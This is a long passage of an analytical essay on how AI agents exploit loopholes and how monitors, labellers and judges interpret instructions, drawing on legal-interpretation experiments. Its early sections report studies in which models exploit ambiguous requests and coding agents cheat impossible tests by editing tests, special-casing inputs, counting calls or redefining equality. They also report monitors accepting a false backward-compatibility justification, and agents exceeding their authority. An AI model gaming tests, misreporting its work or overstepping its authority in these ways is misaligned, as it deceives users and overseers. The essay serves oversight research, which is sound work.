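In a later set of studies with adults, *Loopholes*, Bridgers, Qian and colleagues (2025) found that people expect someone to use a loophole mainly when that person's goals conflict with the requester's and refusing outright would have bad consequences for them. A developer can easily create both conditions for an agent by rewarding it for finishing and giving it no acceptable way to say that it can't.

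Early language models were not very good at finding loopholes. In *Comparing the Evaluation and Production of Loophole Behavior* (2023), Murthy, Parece and colleagues asked people and eight models to invent loopholes for 36 everyday situations. People succeeded 77.4% of the time, and the best model, GPT-3.5, succeeded 59.9% of the time. Of the other models, only GPT-3 could do it reliably.

*Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* (Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin, 2025) tested whether models would use loopholes against a user. The researchers told each model to keep as many of its gold rings, pencils or other objects as possible, but to comply with the user, who then asked for "some". In 318 of 480 trials, Llama-3.1-70B handed over exactly one object. It did so even when it had 10,000. When asked separately, the model always answered that the user wanted more than one,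 so it hadn't misunderstood the request.

Behaviour varied a lot between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet usually gave more than one object, but was the quickest of the commercial models to exploit an ambiguous rule in a card game. In one example it listed both readings and chose the one that earned it 90 points instead of 10. Choi and colleagues gave the models a goal that conflicted with the user's, so the experiment is better evidence that models can exploit ambiguity than that they are inclined to. It also shows that training a model to understand users better won't by itself stop it from exploiting their words.

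### Tests that no honest program can pass

Programming agents can face a similar conflict even when nobody has given them a selfish goal. For *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) changed the tests in existing programming tasks to contradict the written specification. In some tasks they altered one expected answer, so that a test expected 3 where the specification implied 2. In others they added a second test that contradicted the first. They told the agents to follow the specification, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong, so an agent could pass only by cheating.

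There were 349 tasks from large, real software projects and 103 shorter puzzles, each with both kinds of change. GPT-5 cheated in 76% of the large-project tasks with one altered answer and 54% of those with contradictory tests. It cheated in only 2.9% of the puzzles with one altered answer. Developers have released several stronger models since October 2025, so these rates may not describe current agents.

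The methods of cheating are probably more durable than the rates. Some agents simply edited the tests, which broke an express instruction. Others obeyed that instruction and found a way round it:

- They special-cased the inputs, as in the delivery example.
- They counted how often a test had called the program and changed the answer on the second call.
- They redefined "equals", so that a value counted as equal to any text the test compared it with.

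Anthropic's models and Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests, while GPT-5 and o3 used all of these methods. Making the tests read-only therefore helped more with Claude Opus 4.1 than it would with an agent that mostly uses special-casing. Hiding the tests cut cheating almost to zero, but the agents then did worse on ordinary tasks.

Cheating also fell when Zhong and colleagues let the agents refuse a faulty task by flagging it for a human and stopping. On the contradictory tests in large projects, GPT-5's cheating rate dropped from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1 improved much less. The OpenAI models' results fit Bridgers and colleagues' finding that people expect loopholes when refusing would have bad consequences, although the cause may differ in models.

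Clearer instructions reduced cheating much more on the puzzles than on the large projects. GPT-5 cheated on 92% of the puzzles with contradictory tests under a looser prompt, and on 1% under the strictest one, which told it to stop if a test was wrong and not to adapt the code to fit. On the large projects, a similar change of wording lowered its rate only from 66% to 54%.

Two Claude models acting as monitors also had trouble with the large projects, where they caught only 42% to 65% of the cheating, compared with 86% to 89% on the puzzles. In one case, the task was to stop Django, a web framework, from relying on the outdated option names "db" and "passwd". The altered test required "db" to take precedence if a user supplied both the old name and its replacement, "database". Claude Opus 4.1 wrote code that satisfied the test and justified it as backward compatibility, meaning that older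 programs would keep working, and the monitor accepted this explanation.

Backward compatibility is often a good reason for keeping old behaviour, so the second part of the American test might not have caught the problem. The first part would have been more reliable. If the monitor had supplied both names and run the program, it would have seen the outdated name take precedence, which was the problem the user had asked the agent to fix.

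## How much do judges disagree, and why?

Clear statutes rarely reach court, as Easterbrook noted, so famous cases make judges seem to disagree more often than they do. The U.S. Supreme Court divided six to three over insurance tax credits in *King v. Burwell*, over the police sergeant's search in *Van Buren* and over President Trump's tariffs. These splits don't show that judges disagree about most laws, or that a monitor modelled on judges would be too erratic to use.

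### How clear cases drop out

When the law plainly favours one side, the other side usually gives in or settles. The invented numbers below illustrate how strong this effect can be. In this example, judges would disagree about 2% of all disputes under some law. Half of these unclear disputes reach a court, compared with 5% of the clear ones. The loser then appeals in 60% of the unclear cases and 10% of the clear ones.

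| Stage | Clear disputes | Disputes that divide judges | Share that divides judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| All disputes | 9,800 | 200 | 2% |
| Reach a court | 490 | 100 | 17% |
| Go to appeal | 49 | 60 | 55% |

By the last stage, judges disagree about more than half of the cases, though the judges themselves have not changed. In *“Ideology” or “Situation Sense”?*, Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016) list this selection of cases as a weakness of studies that infer judges' politics from decided cases. Tests of monitors can have the same weakness. For example, auto mode did badly on prompts that were deliberately ambiguous.

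Real courts fit the pattern. Three-judge panels on the federal appeals courts are unanimous in the great majority of their cases. The Supreme Court, which picks most of its own cases and often takes those on which lower courts have disagreed, is unanimous in roughly half.

Unanimity can also overstate agreement. Judges on a panel discuss the case before they decide it, and one who mildly disagrees may not think a dissent worth writing. Experiments that put the same problem to many judges separately avoid both difficulties.

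### Judges who answer alone

Samaha (2018) gave 102 appellate judges, most of them from state courts, two invented cases. In one, a drug company accuses a rival of taking its trade name. The law protects a name "used in commerce openly", but the company has only tested the drug for safety and has not yet sold it. In the other, an employer refuses to pay hourly workers for time off to vote, and the judge must decide whether this is "penalizing" them with a reduction in wages.

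Half of the judges saw only the usual arguments from dictionaries, context and precedent. In that group, 88% ruled against the drug company in the trade-name case, and 39% ruled for the employer in the wage case. Two of these judges picked at random would therefore agree about 79% of the time in the trade-name case and about 52% of the time in the wage case, where coin tosses would produce 50% agreement.

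Legal training seems to produce agreement on some problems that divide other people. Kahan and colleagues gave two problems to 253 state judges, 217 lawyers, 284 law students and 800 members of the public. In the first, a group had left 400 refillable water containers in a wildlife preserve, where the law forbade depositing "junk" or "other debris". In the second, a police officer had leaked confidential information without knowing that a law prohibited it, and the law punished only officials who "knowingly violate" the prohibition.

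The public split almost evenly over whether the officer had broken the law, while clear majorities of judges and lawyers thought he had. Clear majorities of both professions also thought the containers were not debris, though between 25% and 40% of the lawyers disagreed, depending on their outlook and on who had left the containers.

### Do readers find the meaning they want?

One explanation for disagreement is that people read their own preferences into a text. *Implicit Bias in Legal Interpretation* (Farnsworth, Guzior and Malani, 2011) tested this on more than 1,500 law students, most of them in their first semester, using problems taken from Supreme Court cases. In one, a drug dealer had offered to trade his gun for cocaine, and the law gave extra prison time to anyone who "uses" a firearm in a drug crime.

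Each student said which side should win as a matter of policy and, setting that view aside, which side's reading was better. The wording of the second question varied. Some students judged for themselves which reading fitted the ordinary meaning, some judged which fitted the drafters' intent, and others said which ordinary readers of English would choose.

Students gave both answers on a four-point scale from one side to the other. The table, calculated from the paper's regression, shows the average change in a student's reading for each one-point change in policy preference. A value of zero would mean that policy preference made no difference.

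| Case | Own view of the ordinary meaning | Drafters' intent | What ordinary readers would think |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gun offered in trade | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.07 |
| Video seller who didn't know a performer was a minor | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.17 |
| False answers on a security form | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.32 |
| Experts' fees claimed as attorney's fees | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| All four together | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.21 |

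Telling the students to set their preferences aside didn't work. Asking them about the drafters hardly helped, perhaps because they imagined lawmakers who thought much as they did. Their predictions of what a court would decide also followed their preferences. Asking about ordinary readers cut the link between their preferences and their answers by more than half.

The same researchers had found a similar pattern in an earlier survey of nearly 1,000 law students, announced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Cool Forthcoming Article*. Students with strong policy preferences were less likely to call a statute ambiguous, but this tendency mostly disappeared when students were asked whether ordinary readers would disagree about it.

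An overseer will most naturally ask what the user wanted, but that is uncomfortably close to asking what a statute's drafters wanted. A monitor that treats deleting old data as good practice may assume that the user does too. It is probably better to ask how a colleague on the user's team would understand the instructions.

The improvement may be smaller than it looks in the table, though. Some students may have preferred a longer sentence for the dealer *because* they thought he had used the gun. If so, part of the link between preference and reading isn't bias, and that part would weaken anyway when students were asked about somebody else's reading.

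People can become less biased and still disagree. In the case of the video seller, the share of students who favoured the defendant's reading ranged from 16% to 89%, depending on their policy preference. When the question was about ordinary readers, the share was between 57% and 63% in every group. Policy preference then made little difference, but the students within each group were still fairly evenly split.

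Kahan and colleagues looked for bias by changing a legally irrelevant fact. Half of the participants read that the people who left the water containers were helping migrants cross the desert, and the other half read that they were building a border fence. In the other case, the leaked information went either to a family planning centre that offered abortion advice or to one that opposed abortion. The researchers measured each participant's outlook with four questions about equality and the role of government, then checked whether participants were more lenient towards the side they sympathised with.

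Members of the public tended to decide according to their sympathies. Among those who favoured hierarchy and individual responsibility, 77% said the migrants' helpers had broken the law, but only 41% said so of the fence builders. Among those who favoured equality and collective responsibility, 52% said so of the helpers and 74% of the fence builders. Averaged over both problems, sympathy changed the chance of finding a violation by 22 percentage points (give or take 6). For judges the estimate was 5 points in the opposite direction (give or take 12), so the study found no bias in them, though it can't exclude one of up to about 7 points.

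On climate change and the legalisation of marijuana, the judges were as divided by outlook as everybody else. Kahan and colleagues think legal experience trains lawyers to notice the features of a case that matter, and that this protects them from the influence of their outlook only while they are doing legal work. If that is right, a security engineer may review an agent's commands impartially but be no fairer than anyone else in judging whether its draft press release is politically slanted.

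The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Farnsworth and colleagues tested beginners, and Kahan's law students were also biased, only somewhat less than the public. The tasks also differed. Sympathy for a party is irrelevant to what a statute means, and judges have practice in ignoring it. It is much harder to separate a view about how severely the law should punish armed drug dealers from the meaning of a law on that subject, and Kahan's experiment doesn't show that judges can do it.

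Another experiment is harder to reconcile with Kahan's. As Samaha recounts, Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn had a group of mostly federal trial judges spend up to 50 minutes on an appeal in a war crimes case, with briefs and a precedent to read. A legally irrelevant description of the defendant affected whether the judges upheld the conviction, while the content of the precedent, which was weak and not binding, made no detectable difference. Each version had only six to eleven judges, so the result is fragile, but the task was closer to real work than a short written problem. Judges may find it easier to ignore a sympathetic party when they have less to think about.

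### Judging clarity before seeing the answer

Courts often decide first whether a text is clear, and turn to certain other evidence only if it isn't. *How Clear is “Clear”?* observes that much can depend on this decision. Yet Brett Kavanaugh, then an appeals judge, said in a lecture published by the Heritage Foundation (2018) that "no definitive guide exists" for making it. Garner writes in *Ambiguity in Law* that judges define ambiguity carefully but are remarkably reluctant to call the text in front of them ambiguous.

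Samaha used the other half of his judges to test whether they could rate a statute's clarity without being influenced by outside evidence. These judges also read a piece of evidence that favoured the plaintiff. In the trade name case it was committee reports from the legislature, and in the wages case it was a government agency's view. He told them to ignore this evidence when rating the statute's clarity, and to use it only if the statute was fairly or totally unclear.

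In the trade name case, judges seem to have used the committee reports only when they found the text unclear, as the instructions allowed. The reports had no detectable effect on the clarity ratings, or on the rulings of judges who found the text clear enough. Among the few who found it unclear, support for the defendant fell from 79% to 33%.

In the wages case, the agency's view raised the judges' average rating of the statute's clarity from 2.94 to 3.50 on a five-point scale, although the statute's wording was the same. Among judges who rated the statute clear enough to rule out using the agency's view, support for the employer fell from 35% to 15%. This drop is of borderline statistical significance, but it suggests that some judges adopted the agency's answer and then felt that the text had been clear all along.

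Experiments on inadmissible evidence, which Samaha also describes, had similarly mixed results. Trial judges who learned of an improperly obtained confession in a $200 robbery and excluded it were not significantly more willing to convict than judges who never heard of it. In a later experiment, in which the robbery also involved a murder, judges who had heard the confession were consistently more willing to convict, regardless of how the police obtained it.

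Withholding persuasive material from an overseer is therefore safer than telling the overseer to disregard it. Anthropic withholds the agent's remarks, and ProvenanceGuard withholds the action the agent proposed. A developer could also have one model assess whether the request is clear, and record its answer before another model judges the action.

Kavanaugh proposed that judges stop making so much depend on whether a text is clear and simply choose the best reading. That suits a court, but an overseer that can ask the user needs to identify unclear requests, even when one reading is slightly better than the other.

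### Why a shared method doesn't bring agreement

Judges may disagree even when they ignore their preferences and follow the same rules, because the rules can conflict. In 1950 the American legal scholar Karl Llewellyn listed 28 canons for reading statutes and paired each with an accepted canon that pointed the other way. The rule against surplusage, for example, appears beside one that lets a court disregard words that were inserted by mistake or that contradict the rest of the statute.

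Suppose a user writes, "Delete the caches and the temporary files." If the project's caches are all temporary files, the first canon suggests that "temporary files" covers more than the caches, while the second lets an overseer conclude that the user was repeating themselves.

Many of Llewellyn's pairs are less contradictory than they look, because the second canon is an exception to the first. But a judge still has to decide whether the exception applies, which leaves room for suspicion about motives. In *Traditional and Computational Canons*, Martínez (2025) describes a longstanding question about whether judges cite canons and dictionaries to discover ordinary meaning or as "window-dressing for a preferred outcome".

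Kahan and colleagues quote Llewellyn as calling the outcome of legal disputes "predictable to a truly amazing degree". He attributed this to what he called situation sense, an experienced lawyer's ability to recognise what kind of case it is. On his account, judges agree more because of shared experience than because of the written rules, so a monitor given only the rules might not reproduce that agreement.

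Judges also differ about which rules to follow. Abbe Gluck, a law professor, and Richard Posner, a former judge, surveyed 42 federal appeals judges about their methods. Younger judges tended to be more "rule-oriented", according to Notice & Comment's *Adler on Gluck & Posner on Judges as Statutory Interpreters*. Some judges were also sceptical of accepting a government agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law, according to The Volokh Conspiracy. Federal courts have since abandoned that practice.

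Judges who share a method can still reach opposite results. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the Supreme Court had to decide whether a 1964 law that forbids employers to discriminate against a worker "because of" sex covers firing someone for being gay or transgender. The majority opinion and both dissents claimed to follow the text.

Justice Gorsuch, writing for six justices, interpreted the words one at a time. He reasoned that if an employer fires a man for being attracted to men but keeps a woman who is attracted to men, it has fired the man because of his sex. Justice Alito, joined by Justice Thomas, asked what people in 1964 would have understood the law to forbid, and compared the majority opinion to a pirate ship sailing under a textualist flag. Justice Kavanaugh accused the majority of confusing literal meaning with ordinary meaning. He wrote that a pushchair is literally a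 vehicle, but no good judge would apply a park's ban on vehicles to it.

Eskridge, Slocum and Tobia (2023), in *Textualism's Defining Moment*, identify twelve kinds of choice that textualism leaves open. At least two of them divided the justices in *Bostock*: whether to build the meaning of a phrase from its separate words or take the phrase as a whole, and whether to apply an old definition to whatever now fits it or only to what people thought it covered at the time. Other choices concern whether a word has an everyday or a technical meaning, how much of the surrounding law counts as context, which precedents matter, and when a judge may escape an unwelcome result. Eskridge and colleagues conclude that textualists need to define their method better.

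The cases they discuss are mostly hard ones from the Supreme Court, so the selection effect applies here too. Textualism may settle thousands of easy disputes that nobody writes articles about. Still, two monitors told to "follow the plain words of the request" could face the same choices. Suppose a user says, "Delete the inactive accounts." One monitor might take "inactive" in its everyday sense and approve deleting accounts that nobody has used for a year. The other might notice that the company's database uses "inactive" as a status for customers who have stopped paying. They could also disagree about whether to count accounts that became inactive after the user wrote the message.

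The developer can settle some of this in advance with a list of instructions, such as to prefer the project's own terms to everyday ones. The list will never be complete, but even a short one would remove disagreements that have nothing to do with what the user wanted.

### When everyone agrees

How often several reviewers agree with a monitor may be an unreliable measure of its accuracy, because the reviewers could all be making the same mistake. In the case of the drug dealer's gun, most of the law students, whatever their policy preferences, thought ordinary readers would side with the dealer, who had offered the gun as payment and never threatened anyone with it. The Supreme Court had decided in 1993, by six votes to three, that he did "use" it. The Court may have misread ordinary English, or the students may have misjudged ordinary readers, and the students' agreement doesn't settle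 which.

People with the same training can also share a mistake. Judges and lawyers largely agreed about what "knowingly" covered in the case of the police officer, while the public was evenly divided. The lawyers' reading is probably the better guide to a criminal statute, because courts read such statutes in light of earlier decisions. But if a user with no technical background types "reset my laptop", a panel of programmers might agree at once that this means erasing it, when the user only wanted to restart it.

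Agreement is even weaker evidence if the reviewers have seen each other's answers. The five appeals courts that overlooked the deadline Easterbrook found for class action appeals did not check independently, because the later ones could read the earlier decisions. Reviewers of an agent's actions should record their answers before comparing them.

A developer can also make monitors agree artificially by giving them a rule for close cases. Samaha illustrates the drawback with a simple model in which a judge adds up five pieces of evidence, each of which favours one side strongly or weakly, or is unclear. The evidence is evenly balanced about 12% of the time. If the judge holds one piece back and looks at it only to break a tie, fewer than 3% of cases remain undecided. But in about 5% of cases the judge reaches the wrong result, because the piece held back would have changed the answer. Two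 monitors with the same tie-breaking rule would make the same mistakes, so a developer who compared their verdicts would not detect them.

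## How do people without legal training judge a broken instruction?

Most people who instruct agents, like the user who typed "reset my laptop", choose words that they expect other people to understand, so how ordinary readers apply an instruction is evidence of what its author meant. Ordinary judgement also directly shapes monitors if a developer pays people to label an agent's actions as allowed or forbidden, then trains or tests a monitor on those labels.

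### Pulling the words and the purpose apart

An act that breaks a rule's words usually defeats its purpose too, so a person's verdict on it doesn't show whether they relied on the words or the purpose. Experimenters therefore write cases in sets of four. In an example from *An experimental guide to vehicles in the park* (Struchiner, Hannikainen and Almeida, 2020), John bans shoes in his home to keep it clean. The last column applies the same design to an agent whose user wants to keep an online shop from going down and has said "don't edit anything in the settings folder".

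| Type of case | John's guest | The agent |
|---|---|---|
| Breaks words and purpose | Walks in wearing dirty boots | Changes a setting and the shop goes down |
| Breaks only the words | Tries on brand new shoes indoors | Corrects a spelling mistake in a note in the folder |
| Defeats only the purpose | Walks in barefoot with muddy feet | Edits a file elsewhere and the shop goes down |
| Neither | Walks in barefoot with clean feet | Edits a draft page elsewhere |

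Struchiner and colleagues gave 200 volunteers cases like these under four rules, including the ban on vehicles in the park that Hart and Fuller argued about. Both a rule's words and its purpose affected the volunteers' judgments, but the words had more effect. Volunteers saw a violation in about 62% of the cases that broke only the words, and in 22% of those that defeated only the purpose.

An earlier study in the same paper asked 272 volunteers about a restaurant that bans dogs to keep them from bothering customers. Nearly everyone (96%) said a misbehaving dog broke the rule, and 7% said a goldfish did. Most (90%) said a quiet dog in a handbag broke it, but only 48% said a guide dog did. Participants had rated both animals as clearly dogs and as about equally unlikely to bother anyone, so neither the rule's wording nor its stated purpose explains the gap. Presumably they thought a blind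 customer had a good reason to bring a dog.

About half of the volunteers in the four-rule study had some legal training, though they showed the same pattern as the rest. Most participants were Brazilian. The exact weight people give to a rule's wording also depends on the examples. Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2025), in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, tested 115 people on four similar rules, and the wording had about a tenth less influence in newly written cases than in the published ones.

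The 22% figure suggests a problem with checking a monitor against ordinary judgement, because an agent that exploits a loophole also defeats the purpose of its instructions without violating their text. If labellers only say whether the agent broke its instructions, many may pass an agent that special-cased its tests.

### Breaking a rule and deserving a penalty

People answer differently when the question is about punishment. In *The letter versus the spirit of the law*, Garcia, Chen and Gordon (2014) asked American internet users to imagine they had committed various driving and parking offences. Each row below comes from a separate group of about 30 or 40 people.

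| What the driver did | "It was illegal" | "It violated the law's intention" | "I should get a ticket" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drove at 57 mph where the limit is 55 | 75% | 40% | 0% |
| Drove at 87 mph on the same road | 90% | 100% | 88% |
| Parked over the line, beside a wall | 87% | 52% | 52% |
| Parked over the line, into the next space | 93% | 97% | 97% |
| Is disabled, but used a disabled space in a friend's car that lacked the required plate | 83% | 37% | 57% |
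| Isn't disabled, but used the space in a car with the plate | 23% | 80% | 33% |

Garcia and colleagues conclude that violating a law's spirit adds to blame beyond what breaking its letter explains. The first four rows support this conclusion, since all four drivers broke the letter and the law's purpose made a large difference to who people thought deserved a ticket. But in the last two rows, more people would ticket the disabled driver, who broke only the letter, than the driver who violated only the spirit. With 30 people in each group, that difference could be due to chance, but it is in the same direction as Struchiner's result.

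Three quarters of the first group thought that driving at 57 was illegal, but none of them wanted the driver to get a ticket. A developer could get a similar split by asking one set of labellers whether an agent exceeded its instructions and another set whether a monitor should have stopped it. Both questions are reasonable, but a monitor trained on a mixture of both sets of answers would not learn to answer either one.

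### Approving of the person

Struchiner's guide dog case suggests that people judge someone more leniently when they sympathise with them. Flanagan, Almeida and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Moral Appraisals Guide Intuitive Legal Determinations* by varying the rule-breaker's character while keeping the rule and the breach the same. In one scenario, a blind man brings a well-behaved guide dog into a restaurant that bans dogs. In one version he looks after the dog properly, and in the other he is cruel to it, carrying it in an uncomfortable carrier after an operation. The rule has nothing to do with cruelty, yet across four such scenarios, 168 students rated the blameless person's breach at 2.60 on a seven-point scale and the blameworthy person's at 4.37.

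Perhaps the students called the cruel owner a rule-breaker because they had no other way to condemn him. Flanagan and colleagues therefore ran a version in which 213 online participants rated the person's conduct separately. The gap shrank to 4.06 against 4.74 but didn't disappear. Struchiner and colleagues had also found that a separate question about blame changes the verdict. Their participants rated breaches of the words and of the purpose about the same without the question (3.46 and 3.54 out of seven), but rated breaches of the words higher with it (4.58 against 3.45). Labellers should probably get a separate question about whether the agent behaved badly, even if nobody uses the answer.

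The morality of a rule's purpose also affects how people judge violations. In another of Flanagan's experiments, 127 students on an introductory law course read about rules with either a decent or a wicked purpose. One rule, for example, forbade family members to touch anyone outside the home, either to avoid a dangerous virus or to protect the family's "racial purity". Defeating a decent purpose raised the violation rating by about two points out of seven, while defeating a wicked one raised it by about a third of a point, which could be chance. So these students gave weight to the author's aims when they shared them, whereas a purposivist judge is supposed to carry out those aims whether or not the judge shares them.

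An overeager agent almost always appears to mean well. If people judge software as they judge restaurant customers, a monitor trained on their verdicts would be most lenient towards overeagerness, the failure that Anthropic mainly built its monitor to catch. It might also ignore the purpose of an instruction that labellers found petty, such as a manager's request that every report use the same ugly template. However, the experiments were all about human beings, and people may feel less sympathy for a program.

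Instructions to labellers can reduce bias in their judgments. Katz, a legal scholar at Bar-Ilan University, ran two experiments with 300 lay people and 339 legal practitioners. Sympathy for one side swayed participants less when Katz told them to follow a law's plain meaning than when he told them to consider the legislature's intention or good policy. Farnsworth similarly found that law students' preferences affected their judgments less when they predicted how ordinary readers would understand the words.

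### Four seconds or fifteen

Flanagan and colleagues also varied how long people had to think. Half of their 359 online participants had to answer within four seconds. The others had to wait fifteen seconds, with the rule and the facts in front of them again, and explain their answer in writing. When an act broke only the rule's words, participants judged it a violation in 52% of the hurried answers and 67% of the slower ones. When it defeated only the rule's purpose, they judged it a violation in 43% of the hurried answers and 26% of the slower ones. Speed made no detectable difference when words and purpose agreed.

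Flanagan and colleagues infer that people's first reaction is moral and that reflection brings them closer to the text. But the slower group also reread the rule and had to justify their answers in writing, and a written justification may favour the text because the text is easy to cite. For a developer, the cause hardly matters, because labellers who are paid by the item and click quickly will produce a more moralistic monitor than labellers who have to write a sentence about each action.

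Two further experiments tested whether people hold someone to a purpose that is hard to guess. A headmaster bans phones in class, either so that pupils pay attention or, less obviously, so that they don't envy each other's accessories. When the purpose was attention, people thought that defeating it was a slightly clearer violation than breaking the words of the rule, but when the purpose was preventing envy, they thought breaking the words was much the clearer violation. Whether the pupil knew the purpose made no difference.

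The first part of that is a fair standard for agents, which can't be expected to guess a user's private reasons, but the last part isn't. Suppose the user says, "Don't edit the settings folder tonight, the auditors are copying it." Few people would guess that reason from the ban alone, but the user has told this agent. If it shuts down the machine that the auditors are copying from, it has ignored something it knew, and a monitor that learned to judge as laypeople do might give that little weight.

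### Why the words win when people have to agree

The preference for text extends beyond Brazil and Ireland. In *Coordination and expertise foster legal textualism*, Hannikainen and colleagues (2022) found it overall in a survey experiment across 15 countries, though its strength varied markedly because moral judgements affected people's verdicts to different degrees. Legal experts were more inclined than lay people to set those judgements aside, so they followed the text more closely.

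The same paper, whose studies had 5,794 participants in total, offers an explanation. In a game for two players who could not communicate, participants stuck more closely to a rule's literal meaning when they had an incentive to match their partner's answer. The literal meaning is a focal point, an answer that each player can expect the other to pick.

Struchiner's guide dog shows why this works. If 48% of people think it breaks the rule and each follows their own judgement, two people picked at random agree with probability

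0.48² + 0.52² ≈ 0.50

which is no better than tossing coins. If both ask only whether a guide dog is a dog, they will agree nearly every time.

This is a good argument for reading a company's security policy literally, since many employees and several monitors have to apply it without consulting each other. It is a weaker argument for reading a user's request that way, because the user and the agent can usually talk. It also suggests a risk in training, because a developer who rewards monitors for matching one another, or pays labellers a bonus for agreeing with the majority, recreates the game and will probably get more literal verdicts. Those verdicts would be consistent, but they would keep the blind customer out.

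### Dictionaries and word counts

An overseer that wants the ordinary meaning of a word might prefer to look it up rather than rely on people's inconsistent judgments. Judges often do this by consulting a dictionary or searching a corpus, a large database of real writing and speech, to see how people use the word.

In 2020 Kevin Tobia, one of the researchers behind the babysitter survey, compared both methods with the way people understand the same words, and found that both can give answers unlike those of ordinary readers. Dictionaries tend to be too broad and databases too narrow. A definition of "vehicle" as a means of carrying people or things includes a pushchair. A database returns mostly cars and lorries, because people write about those most, so a judge who relies on it may wrongly conclude that anything rarer isn't a vehicle. *Testing Textualism's "Ordinary Meaning"* (2022) describes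 surveys that test textualist judges by asking ordinary people statutory questions and comparing their answers with the judges' opinions.

The choice of database is another problem. *Statutory Interpretation and Corpus Evidence* notes that the collection American lawyers often use has too little spoken and conversational English, and recounts one lawyer's argument that a corpus should represent the group whose usage is in question. For a request to an agent, that group is the user's team. Searching the team's old messages for "clean up" would give better evidence than any dictionary, provided the overseer read the messages rather than just counting them.

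Ordinary readers don't always want words taken in their everyday sense. *Ordinary Meaning and Ordinary People* uses survey results to argue for a presumption that words in a statute have their legal meaning. People who read a programmer's request to "kill the orphans" may likewise assume that it has a technical sense (stopping programs whose parent process has ended), even if they don't know what that sense is. These labellers can recognise that they need help, but they can't tell whether the agent did what it was asked.

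### When the author can answer for herself

In all these experiments, participants judge a rule that somebody else made, whereas an agent's user gave the instruction themselves. *Assistant or Actor? (2026)*, a study of students using a general-purpose agent, suggests that users can be harder to please than onlookers. It describes "delegation regret", in which students generally rated the agent's work as successful but were unhappy that it had acted without permission, especially when it sent emails. One called it "scary" to see the agent do this on their behalf. In the babysitter survey, by contrast, onlookers who heard that the children had fun mostly accepted the trip to the amusement park.

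However, a user's later complaint doesn't prove that the agent overstepped. One student admitted to having initiated sending the email but still thought the agent should have paused first. People can regret an instruction, or realize they had a limit only after someone crosses it.

Even a careful third party can't always tell what a user meant to allow. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization (2026)*, a human annotator and an AI judge separately checked 100 records of agents at work, and agreed in 97 of them about whether the agent had exceeded its authority. In one of the other three, a user had asked the AI agent to send the dates of some shows to a booking agent. It also sent the venue, city, ticket tier and a short memo. The annotator thought the extras went beyond the request, while the AI judge treated them as context. Both readings are sensible, and a real user could have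 quickly said which one they meant.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach? (2026)*, participants reviewed each action the agent had carried out and marked it "Fine with it", "Not what I wanted" or "Not sure". The last option is useful because having only approval and disapproval to choose from would hide the cases where the user never had a view.

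Whether a third party's reading is the right standard depends on what the overseer needs to know. If it needs to know what the user wants and she is available, it should ask her. Her answer becomes part of the instruction, so a third party's reading of her earlier words hardly matters. If a developer wants to know afterwards whether the agent made a mistake, an informed third party may be a better judge than the user, who remembers what she had in mind and may overestimate how much of it she wrote down. Under agency law, the test is what the agent could reasonably have believed from what she said. The third party should see the messages and team notes the agent saw, but not the outcome.

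Users are also poor at noticing an agent's failures. For *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected complaints about agents from Reddit, sorted them into 23 kinds of failure, and asked 73 experienced users about each kind. These users thought the most serious failures were also the hardest to notice. A user who marks nothing as unwanted may therefore have missed the worst failures, and a developer who treats unmarked actions as approved will train the monitor to miss them too.

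## Do language models read the same rule the same way?

A developer who finds human labellers too slow or too sympathetic can have language models judge an agent's actions instead, as in auto mode. But two models given the same rule and facts often reach opposite verdicts, and rewording the question may change a single model's verdict. The Princeton researchers who treat a model's written principles as statutes (He and colleagues) measured the disagreement between models and tried two remedies borrowed from law.

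### Five models and 56 rules

He and colleagues adapted 56 rules from the constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in 2023, and reworded each one as a command, such as "Your response must demonstrate caution and conservative judgment". Five models that anyone can download (Qwen2.5-32B, Qwen3-32B, Llama 3.3-70B, Gemma 2-27B and Gemma 3-27B) judged whether ChatGPT's replies in real conversations with people complied with each rule. The models answered yes or no without giving reasons, and always gave their most probable answer, so random variation doesn't explain the differences between them. The group tested all 56 rules on 1,000 conversations, and the five rules the models disagreed on most on 5,000.

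Their measure of disagreement is entropy, which comes from information theory. If a share p of the judges answer yes, the entropy in bits is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The entropy is 0 if all the judges agree and 1 if they divide equally. When five judges split four to one, it is 0.8 × 0.32 + 0.2 × 2.32 = 0.72. A three-to-two split gives 0.97. The first dissenter therefore adds far more entropy than the second, so one model that regularly disagrees with the rest can make a rule look very ambiguous.

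On 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the conversations. The two rules with the most dissent require a response to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit" (86%) and to "clearly recognize a right to universal equality", along with fair treatment and protection against discrimination (94%). Five coin tosses would also fail to all land the same way about 94% of the time.

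The models probably weren't guessing, though. In a separate test, He and colleagues had Qwen2.5-32B read each rule in twelve ways, and its verdicts on the equality rule changed less than on any other. Each model may interpret the rule in its own consistent way. Most conversations have nothing to do with equality. If somebody asks for a pancake recipe, a literal judge can fail the reply because it doesn't recognise any right, while a more relaxed one can pass it because it does nothing wrong. A developer who tested only one monitor, however often, wouldn't discover this disagreement.

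### Telling the models how to read

The twelve ways of reading come from Scalia and Garner's canons. Under the "narrow" strategy, which represents textualism, the judge applies the ordinary meaning of the words without guessing at a purpose. Under the "broad" strategy, which represents purposivism, the judge may depart from the literal text to serve the rule's purpose. That is closer to Brewer's opinion in *Holy Trinity* than to Hart and Sacks, who wouldn't give words a meaning they can't bear. The other ten strategies are single canons, such as the rule against surplusage and the omitted-case canon.

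He and colleagues first checked how the models read a rule without instructions on how to interpret it. They picked out the conversations where the narrow and broad strategies produced opposite verdicts, and checked which verdict the model had given on its own. All five models leaned towards the broad reading overall, some more than others. The lean varied by rule, and most of the models read a ban on offending non-western cultural traditions narrowly. The overall lean towards broad readings may help explain why Anthropic's monitor inferred consent too readily, but judging a chatbot's reply against a rule is a different task from deciding what a user agreed to.

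The group then gave all five models the same strategy and measured their disagreement again. The table shows the average entropy for the five most divisive rules under three of the twelve strategies.

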